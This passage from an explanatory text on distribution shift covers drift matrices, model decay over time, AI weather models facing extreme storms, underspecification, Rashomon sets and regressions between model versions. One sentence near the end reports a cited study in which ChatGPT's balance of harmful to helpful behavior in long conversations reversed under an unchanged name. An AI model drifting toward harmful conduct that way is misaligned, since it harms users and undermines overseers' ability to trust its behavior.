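Here $f_i$ is the model trained on all data up to period $i$, $\mathcal D_j$ is the data from period $j$, and perf is accuracy or some other score. For periods that the model trained on, the test uses only cases held back from training. With invented accuracies in percent, the lender's matrix might look like this:

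| Trained on applicants up to | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 84 |
| 2021 | 88 | 87 | 82 | 86 |
| 2022 | 87 | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| 2023 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 90 |

A random split of all four years would give an accuracy of about 86.75 percent, the average of the bottom row. Only the scores to the right of the diagonal are forecasts, because the model in the bottom row has already trained on applicants from every year it is tested on. Outcomes take three years to arrive, so the lender could not put the 2020 model into service until about the end of 2023. The top right cell, 84 percent, is therefore the closest to the model's real working conditions.

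Holzinger and Colletti summarize a matrix with two averages, one of the diagonal and one of all the future cells. For the lender, these are 87.25 percent and 84.2 percent. They call the difference decay, and here it is about three percentage points.

Decay compares scores along a row, where the model stays the same and the test year changes, so a difficult year looks like aging. Every model in the table did badly on 2022, so the model trained up to 2022 appears to gain four points on 2023. Comparing scores down a column avoids this problem, because the test year stays the same and only the model changes. On the 2023 applicants, the four models score 84, 86, 88 and 90 percent from oldest to newest, so accuracy falls two points for each year of a model's age. The same is true for 2021 and 2022. Along the rows, the change ranges from an eight-point loss to a four-point gain. The later models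 have also trained on more loans, though, so a column doesn't isolate the effect of age.

### Which models lose the most

Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices for three tasks. The one covering the longest period uses the 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The researchers trained 12 networks from scratch and also tried nine image models that other groups had pretrained on large collections. They froze the pretrained models and fitted only a final layer to the portraits.

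The convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, did best within the training period. The largest scored about 93 percent in that period and 79.0 percent on future years, a drop of 13.7 points. The smallest multilayer perceptron, whose design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors, fell from about 69 percent to 62.3 percent, a drop of 7.1 points. The frozen models lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

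Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to which parts of the image the networks use. They mapped which pixels influenced the result and found that a convolutional network trained on images up to 1970 depended mostly on two small spots at the eyes, while a perceptron used the whole frame. They argue that the details that best separate the classes in one period are also the first to stop being informative. They recommend considering how long a model will run before retraining, and not choosing it only by its accuracy within the training period.

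The paper's results are also a reason not to choose a model by how little accuracy it loses over time. The large convolutional network lost nearly twice as much accuracy as the small perceptron but was still the most accurate of all 21 models on future years. Random guessing would have lost no accuracy over time, much as the lender's model that approved everyone had no gap under attack.

The second task was to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. The squared error of recurrent networks, which process a review word by word, rose by up to 0.128, to 0.824. The error of networks that ignored word order rose by only 0.075 to 0.089 but ended slightly higher, at 0.834 to 0.848. When models were trained only on the first half of 2014, the networks that ignored word order did better on later reviews, with an average error of 0.993, compared with 1.101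 for the recurrent networks.

Models decayed little on the third task, sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The networks trained for the task started with ranking scores of about 97 to 98 percent and lost about three points, whatever their design. Two of the frozen models lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

Some of the portrait results did not show the expected decay. All 21 models trained up to 1944 did worse on later years, but 18 of those trained up to 1978 did better. The largest convolutional network classified 85.9 percent of the 1978 portraits correctly and 91.4 percent of later ones, probably because 1978 was a hard year for any model, like 2022 in the lender's table. Nineteen of the models trained up to 2012 also improved, but there was only one later year to test them on.

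The overall averages also depend heavily on early models, because these are tested on more future years. The number of test years falls from more than a hundred for a model trained only on the first year to one for a model trained on nearly all of them. About three-quarters of the future scores therefore come from models trained on the first half of the timeline, and those trained on 1905 alone did no better than chance. The ranking of the designs also changes with the training period. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen ones lost more accuracy on average than the convolutional ones (21.4 points against 16.7), the reverse of the overall ranking.

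### Language models and the age of their text

Thomas and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing models down the columns and giving each the same amount of data. They used FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, three large collections of web pages for training language models. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and go back to 2013.

The mix of topics and the grammar of the text in these collections moved further from those of 2013 almost every year. Some of this change comes from how the archive gathers pages. The sharpest break came in 2017, when Common Crawl began adding pages linked to the million most popular sites, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the estimated share of machine-written text rose sharply in the two collections that extend past that date.

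To find out whether these changes affect performance, the researchers trained a separate language model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If $L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on year $s$ and tested on year $t$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

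The excess loss is a model's loss on a test year minus the loss of the model trained on that year, which removes the effect of the year's difficulty. In all three collections, it was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year. Part of the difference may arise because a page from 2024 can discuss the events of 2014 but not the reverse. In practice, models are always trained on data from before they are used, which is the harder direction. Thomas and colleagues trained one model per year and collection and present the excess losses as shaded grids, so the experiment is better evidence for steady growth in the loss than for any particular yearly increase.

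Nobody can fill in a whole drift matrix for a large commercial model, because that would mean training it again for every year. But researchers can fill in one row by testing a finished model on questions from different years. Thomas and colleagues did this with 19 versions of open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. Their 12 dated datasets include patents, court citations, software vulnerabilities, medical abstracts and financial reports.

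They also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two of the datasets, without web access or extended reasoning. In one task, the models had to identify the papers cited in a paragraph after the citations were hidden. Both models' scores fell as the publication dates of the citing papers moved from 2012 to 2025. In the other task, the models answered questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later articles.

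Every test item dates from before the models' release in 2026, so neither trend shows how a model's accuracy changes as it ages. A single row also cannot separate the effect of age from that of difficulty. For example, the citation task offers every paper cited in the source as a possible answer, so longer reference lists would make it harder for any model.

### Predicting next year's score

A model's score depends on the date of the questions, even if the cause is unclear, but most benchmarks report one average over all dates. Thomas and colleagues tested how well that average predicts a model's score on the following year's questions. Across the open models and datasets, the mean error was 3.1 percentage points. Using only the latest year's score reduced it to 2.0 points. The error grew with the age of the single-year score they used.

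More elaborate forecasts added little at yearly intervals. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, had an error of 1.9 points. Fitting a straight line through the earlier scores gave an error of 2.8 points, worse than assuming no change. The forecasting methods helped with monthly scores, where the error was 2.2 points using the historical average, 1.7 using the latest month's score and 1.3 using Chronos-2.

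The gain was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems grouped by month of release. For the 28 models on its public leaderboard, predicting the next month's score from the historical average gave an error of 15.5 points, compared with 8.5 points from the latest month's score. Models may have seen some of the older problems in training, which would raise their early scores. Even when the comparison included only months after each model's training data ended, using the latest score reduced the error by 39 percent.

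A difference of a point or two in accuracy can decide which model someone chooses. In one dataset, the task is to predict a scientific paper's subject category from its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical average for all 11 years forecast, but a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering was the best model in 10 of them, because the average still included the years before Qwen overtook Llama. Across all the datasets, forecasts that used dates roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy. With monthly data, though, choosing by the latest score was worse than choosing by the average. Much of the latest score's predictive value comes from rises and falls common to all models, which don't help rank them.

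Training on older examples can also lower accuracy. Thomas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to identify the underlying weakness in reports of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labeled examples. Taking all the examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year by 2.63 points on average, and it helped in all 20 combinations of year and number of examples. Among models trained on raw text, those trained on only the last five years of text usually did better on new web pages and medical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on scientific papers.

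### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In all these tests, the later data are still fairly similar to the earlier data. Weather forecasting allows a harsher test, because the atmosphere can produce events more extreme than any on record. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while conventional models calculate forecasts from physics.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created unseen conditions for FourCastNet, an AI weather model that learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which the lowest air pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained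 one version on the full data and another on data with a random quarter removed but all strong cyclones kept. Two more versions lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. They trained each of the five versions five times, which gave 25 models.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on full data and on randomly thinned data predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, but made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose pressure dropped to 960 hectopascals in ERA5, all of its forecasts began with the storm weakening.

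The failure would have been hard to notice beforehand, and an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed it. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as good as the others on ordinary global weather, on weaker cyclones and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

The training data still contained plenty of equally low pressures from winter storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues explain that low pressure is closely linked to high wind in the tropics but much less so elsewhere, because different processes drive the two kinds of storm. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. The versions trained without one basin's cyclones still predicted intensification there for all the storms tested, and the version without Western Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms in that basin. The predictions depended on whether the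 training data contained events that worked in the same way, wherever they had happened.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Despite the results of that experiment, AI models have a very good record on real hurricanes. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that a former branch chief at the center found that DeepMind's model beat every other computer model that season on both the path and the strength of Atlantic storms. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a preliminary comparison covering 13 storms, in which the DeepMind model's five-day position error averaged 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based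 model. The comparison left out the European physics-based model, which has usually been a stronger competitor.

The DeepMind model also gave forecasters confidence that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before it struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. In October 2026, physics-based models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to a DeepMind paper published in *Nature* in August 2026 and reported in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

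In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of cyclone path and strength from FGN, a DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts for each storm, with those from the European weather centre's physics-based equivalent. FGN forecast location better for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. It also located the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, where the physics-based forecasts were closer. DeepMind had trained FGN first on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then on more recent operational data. FGN's predicted winds remained close to the ERA5 pattern, so the further training had not fully corrected the understatement.

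These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, and even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones predicted paths well. Melissa was exceptional, but the working models had been trained on archives that contain other very strong cyclones, which Sun and colleagues had removed from FourCastNet's training data. The two seasons show that AI models can forecast new storms of the kinds in their training data, but not how they would handle a storm stronger than any in the archive. They also provide little evidence of how a single model's accuracy changes over time, because DeepMind has kept releasing new versions.

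### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather can be used to test models on unseen conditions without removing anything from the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, the European centre's high-resolution physics-based model, in places where heat, cold or wind was more extreme than anything in the historical data. For 2020 alone, the test cases included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. The AI models had larger errors than HRES at nearly every forecast range. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang attributes this to the models behaving as if the most extreme values in their training data were a limit.

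Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The AI models in the earlier comparison give one number for each place and time. Most such models learn by minimizing squared error, so that number is an average over possible outcomes. If 34 and 42 degrees are equally likely, the best such forecast is 38, so even a model that has the probabilities exactly right won't predict that a record of 40 will be broken. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might predict 42.

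Wessel and colleagues therefore compared AI models that give many possible outcomes with the European centre's physics-based set of forecasts, using land temperatures from 2022. At three days ahead, the two AI models scored 21 and 24 percent better at forecasting whether a heat record would occur. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, while 9 to 17 percent and 11 to 21 percent were hotter than every forecast from the two AI models, respectively. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to 9 to 16 percent, so much of this gap came from an error that forecasters already know how to fix. The AI models still scored better than the corrected forecasts on the occurrence and intensity of records.

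Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that traces part of the disagreement to scoring. The study scored the same single-number forecasts in several ways. HRES tended to win when only the records that occurred were counted, a method that ignores false alarms and so rewards predicting extremes too often. The AI models generally won on scores that also covered false alarms. These scores are not neutral either, since one of them penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. The AI models predicted records too rarely and HRES produced more false alarms, so a city deciding whether to open cooling centers would have to judge which error would do more harm.

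The ceiling that Zhang described may still exist for events without precedent anywhere. A record in these studies is only a temperature above the previous maximum for that place and time of year. A July temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid, so global training data contains many days like it. Similarly, FourCastNet could predict cyclones in one ocean after training on those in another.

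### A climate outside the historical range

Rising greenhouse gases will push the whole planet outside the range of past data, so climate projections have to extrapolate. Climate emulators are machine learning models that imitate slow physics-based climate simulations with a fraction of the computation. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators on simulations of the years 1850 to 2014, then tested them on 2015 to 2023 and on simulated futures up to 2100 with low and high emissions. Two of the emulators, U-Net and ConvLSTM, are convolutional. The third, ClimaX, is a larger transformer that its developers had already trained on other historical simulations.

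The table covers emulators of one of the study's two climate simulations and gives the change in their error compared with held-back months from the historical period.

| | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 2015–2023 | −2.9% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| Temperature, high emissions | −3.9% | −4.6% | +8.2% |
| Precipitation, 2015–2023 | +2.3% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| Precipitation, high emissions | +7.2% | +6.7% | +8.4% |

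Temperature errors fell for two of the three emulators in a climate outside their training data. Agana Navarro and colleagues attribute this to the strong, steady warming trend, which is easier to imitate than the irregular variation of earlier decades. Errors rose for all three on precipitation, which depends on local thresholds. ClimaX lost the most accuracy but still had the lowest error throughout, as the convolutional networks did on the yearbook portraits.

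These percentages probably understate the problem. All three emulators had errors of about 0.8 to 1.1 even on the historical period, whereas the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. A model that predicts the old climate so poorly has little accuracy to lose in a new one, so the small changes are almost no evidence of how a well-trained emulator would do.

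## Why equally accurate models disagree when conditions change

A drift matrix gives each model one score per year, but two models with the same score can make different decisions about the same people. Suppose the lender trains its model twice on the same loans, from a different random starting point each time, and both versions are 90 percent accurate. One version may approve Ana while the other refuses her.

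Consistency means giving the same case the same answer across training runs, model versions, and small changes to the input that should not matter. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by approving everyone. Accuracy can also hold steady while individual decisions change. If the AI Act's "consistent" performance means only low variance in accuracy, a lender could report 90 percent accuracy every year and comply, even if each new model reversed many of the previous one's decisions. Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, because the lender can run two models on today's applications and count the differences without waiting three years for outcomes.

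### The arithmetic of disagreement

On a yes-or-no question, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of cases, they disagree on a share

$$e_1+e_2-2b$$

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate never disagree if they make the same errors. If their errors are statistically independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of cases and they disagree on 18 percent. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 percent, which is the maximum.

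The same reasoning applies when a new model replaces an old one. If accuracy rises from 90 to 92 percent, the new model is wrong on 8 percent of cases, and the old model may have been right on all of them. In that case the update introduces errors on 8 percent of cases and corrects errors on 10 percent, but average accuracy shows only the two-point gain. If the two models' errors were independent, the figures would be 7.2 and 9.2 percent. An update introduces no new errors only if the old model was also wrong on every case the new one gets wrong, and ordinary training does not require this.

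### What the past data leave open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models may differ wherever the training data do not constrain them.

Suppose the lender adds the number of recent overdrafts to its formula, and every past borrower had exactly as many overdrafts as missed payments. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, say 0.8. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays what it was at the random start. One run might finish with a weight of 0.4 on each input, and another with 0.8 on missed payments and zero on overdrafts. Both models give every past borrower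 the same estimate, so the lender cannot tell them apart by testing them on held-back loans.

Then the government suspends loan payments. An applicant in financial trouble now has four overdrafts but no missed payments, a debt ratio of 0.25 and six years in the same job. The first model estimates a risk of 27 percent and the second 7 percent, so the lender's decision depends on the random seed used in training.

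D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the best model on past data has to rely on a misleading pattern. They cite a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so any model trained for accuracy on them would tend to use it and fail without it. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models would work in the new conditions, but the training procedure doesn't favor them over the others.

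Epidemic forecasts have the same weakness. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.7 with a $D$ of 2. But the model predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and 4.5 percent with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

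In their main experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
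|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy between copies was more than 20 times as large as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how it would do on damaged ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. A good result on one kind of damage also did not predict a good result on another.

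Pairs of copies of the same network gave different answers on 16.0 percent of ImageNet photographs and 50.9 percent of ObjectNet photographs. Much of that increase comes from the copies being wrong more often, since the disagreement rate was about two-thirds of the average error rate on both collections. Copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million other images, were more accurate and disagreed less (6.4 percent on ImageNet and 25.3 percent on ObjectNet). But their accuracy on low-contrast images still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

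D'Amour and colleagues used the records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The versions differed in random seed and type of network unit but scored almost the same on ordinary test data. Staff usually measure creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in a routine morning test, and order extra tests at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The hour of a test therefore reflects the staff's concern as well as the patient's kidney function.

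The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another. The altered data also led two versions that differed only in random seed to reverse their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. A hospital could cause a similar change by reorganizing its testing schedule. In a preliminary test, a version trained without timestamps did just as well on ordinary data, which suggests that the models did not need the time of day to be accurate.

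### The set of good models

Statisticians call this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as all models whose result on the training data is within a small tolerance $t$ of the best one:

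$$\hat{\mathcal R}(t)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathrm{obj}(f)\le \mathrm{obj}(\hat f)+t\}$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of models under consideration, such as decision trees of limited size, and $\hat f$ is the best of them. The objective is the average loss, usually plus a penalty for complexity. The tolerance typically corresponds to one to three percentage points of accuracy.

If an attacker learns to fool the model in use, an operator with a varied set of good models can switch to another without retraining, which Hsu and colleagues call reactive robustness. They prove that two models' error rates on the attacked inputs can differ by no more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If the lender's model is wrong on 60 percent of attacked cases, a replacement that disagrees with it on only 10 percent of all the attacked cases is still wrong on at least half. A replacement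 must therefore disagree with the attacked model to do better, but disagreement helps only where the replacement is right.

How much an attack on one linear model affects another depends on the angle between their weight vectors. The most damaging small change to an input moves it directly against the attacked model's weights. If the two weight vectors have the same length, the change in the second model's score equals the change in the first model's score times the cosine of the angle. The second score therefore moves half as much as the first at 60 degrees and not at all at 90 degrees.

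Hsu and colleagues tested this on small decision trees. They found every permitted alteration that fooled the best tree, then gave the altered cases to the other trees in the set. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate under the attack. For groups of trees, the team reported the accuracy of the most robust tree in each group, but a real operator would first have to notice the attack and then find that tree. An attacker who had seen several models could also design an attack against all of them, although Hsu and colleagues found that switching models still helped when they tested such attacks on decision trees.

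They also prove that the set is stable under a small covariate shift. A model within $t/2$ of the best model on the old population is within $t$ of the best on the new one, provided that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is at most $t^2/8$. With a tolerance of four points ($t = 0.04$), the limit is 0.0002. For the lender, a rise in the self-employed share from 20 to 20.8 percent would nearly reach that limit. The half-and-half mix that followed the rival bank's success has a divergence of 0.19, about a thousand times the limit. The guarantee is only relative to the best available model, so all the models might get worse together.

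Another theorem shows that if 100 of the lender's 10,000 training loans are replaced, every good model stays in the set as long as the tolerance grows by two points. Hsu and colleagues conclude that an institution's choice of model is reproducible. The proof supports only a weaker claim, because each retraining can pick a different model from the set even if the set stays nearly the same.

Variety has a cost when the models leave the building. A lender might give several good models to a regulator or publish them to show that it had alternatives. Hsu and colleagues prove that, as more models become public, their average prediction for an applicant tends towards the average of the whole set, and that the expected distance from the true probability of default is at most

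$$\sqrt{(p-\mu)^2+\frac{(N-m)\,\sigma^2}{(N-1)\,m}}$$

where $p$ is that probability according to the training data, $N$ is the number of models in the set, $m$ is the number released at random, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the set's predictions. Suppose $N$ is 1,000, $\sigma^2$ is 0.16 and the set is right on average. The bound is 0.40 for one model, 0.13 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred.

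To measure the leak, the team trained trees on 100 records and used an existing attack that reconstructs training data by searching for records compatible with all the released trees. The attack made fewer errors when it received more trees, and when those trees were chosen to be as different as possible rather than similar to the best one. Hsu and colleagues caution that learning about the population is not the same as membership inference. When the dataset is large, one record barely changes the set of models, so releasing the set should reveal little about whether Ben's loan is in the data. This argument is weaker with 100 records, where replacing one can shift the tolerance by two points. An attacker who correctly reconstructs individual records also learns who was in the data. Hsu and colleagues advise keeping a varied set of models internally and limiting how many outsiders can see.

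### Cases that an update breaks

When the lender eventually replaces its model, the new one may get some cases wrong that the old one got right. Researchers call these negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that even a few can disrupt systems built around the old model's answers. The lender's update could also invalidate the advice that a refused applicant had followed.

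The harm may fall unevenly. Suppose a minority makes up 20 of every 100 applicants, and the old model is 90 percent accurate for both the minority and everyone else. An update that raises overall accuracy to 92 percent could fix all ten old errors but introduce eight new ones, all in the minority. Accuracy would then fall to 60 percent for the minority and rise to 100 percent for everyone else. In *No Metric Is an Island*, Buselli (2025) calls an improvement that disproportionately harms some groups "unfair regression" and found it in experiments on real datasets.

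How often an updated model gets wrong what the old one got right depends heavily on the task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open language models. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The old model had answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly, and the new one got 365 of those wrong, or 29.3 percent. On school mathematics problems, where the old model was already right about nine times in ten, the new one got only 2.6 percent of the previously correct answers wrong.

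The MMLU-Pro figure probably includes lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat, since the models had to choose an option without working through the problem. On this test, the old model's confidence helped to identify which answers would break. Given one answer that broke and one that survived, the old model had been less confident about the broken one 81 percent of the time. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the figure was 45 percent, no better than chance.

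Sheng and Lu took one answer per question and had each model always choose its most probable next word, so asking again would give the same answer. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single answer does not show how often a model would be right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher on average than Llama 3, but did reliably worse on roughly one question in ten. A test with one answer per question missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, counting both improvements and declines, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable.

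Cacioli also checked how many changes would appear if the version labels were shuffled at random. For a Qwen update, the number of questions answered worse was within the range expected by chance. For Llama, the paper's figures imply two different counts, 206 and 270, and only the larger exceeds the chance level of 229. Ten repetitions of a hard test may be too few to determine how many questions a model answers worse after an update.

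### Changes between versions of commercial models

Xu and Wu (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the version labels a thousand times and applied the same method, they almost never found a change.

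| Update and test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
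| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the models did reliably worse on some questions, even in the four cases where the average score rose. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time, so the share of questions affected would probably be smaller in routine work.

The result in the last row depends on how strictly the researchers scored the answers. When they ignored certain formatting differences, the 3.9-point fall shrank to 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice a change in formatting, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes failures of this kind between versions of Anthropic's Claude models, including a case where a model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, though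 the paper relied on a small number of manual tests.

Judgments without an agreed right answer can change even more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to ICLR, before the machine learning conference had made its decisions. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated on the "accept" side was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, and no paper moved onto the "accept" side. Running each version again on a smaller sample changed the verdict on only one paper, so randomness explains little of the difference.

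The two versions still ranked papers similarly. On a separate batch of 57, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 points. A lender could face the same problem if a new model ranked applicants much as the old one did but gave them all higher risk estimates. Keeping the 20 percent cutoff would then reject many people the old model would have approved. Telling the reviewing models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers did not make their acceptance shares similar. Opus 4.6 put 92 percent of a smaller sample on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 put 12 percent there.

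Guo traced part of the gap to the critiques the models wrote before giving a rating. When models rated these critiques with all scores removed, the newer version's critiques lowered the acceptance share by 35 points. When the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, the newer version's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and the older version's listed 12. An automated check found that the papers supported most of the weaknesses listed by both versions, so the newer version was not simply inventing faults.

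A model can change without getting a new version name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that its provider can reassign to updated models. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. For comparison, the paper cites earlier work on GPT models in which a single version gave different answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time when asked again.

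Staying on the same model version may not prevent changes in behavior either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a hosted model's measured bias halved under an unchanged version identifier, while a related component did not change. Customers who choose a model still do not control the software and settings the provider uses to run it. The study therefore recommends recording the date of every test and repeating a fixed set of questions to detect such changes.

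## Why improving one principle can damage another

Binkyte and colleagues argue that even when many models fit a lender's past data equally well, there may not be one that is also robust, fair, private and easy to explain, because these principles can be incompatible.

### Stability against prediction

They argue from the view that each principle requires stability under a different change: in the environment, a person's group, one training record or irrelevant details of the input. But training for accuracy rewards every pattern that predicts the outcome in past data, including patterns that will not last and patterns the lender has no right to use. If a useful pattern varies with the environment or the group, ignoring it makes the model more stable but less accurate.

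The lender's formula lowers an applicant's estimated risk for each year in their current job, which makes it more accurate on past loans. Older applicants have had more time to build up those years, so this input widens the gap in approval rates between age groups. Applicants can also lie about how long they have held their job, and in a recession that closes whole factories, the input may stop predicting who will repay. Dropping it would help with all these problems but make the formula somewhat less accurate.

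Fairness and privacy can also conflict. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 past borrowers were farmers. To estimate farmers' risk as accurately as everyone else's, the model has to learn a lot from each of those 50 records, but privacy requires it to learn very little from any one record. Binkyte and colleagues point out that noise added equally to all the data obscures the patterns in the smallest groups first.

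The argument shows only that conflicts can occur. If the debt ratio predicts default equally well in every environment and group, the lender can use it without losing any stability.

### A case where the conflict is provable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple prediction problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often. The model sees one strong feature, $x_1$, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, each of which leans very slightly towards it:

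$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

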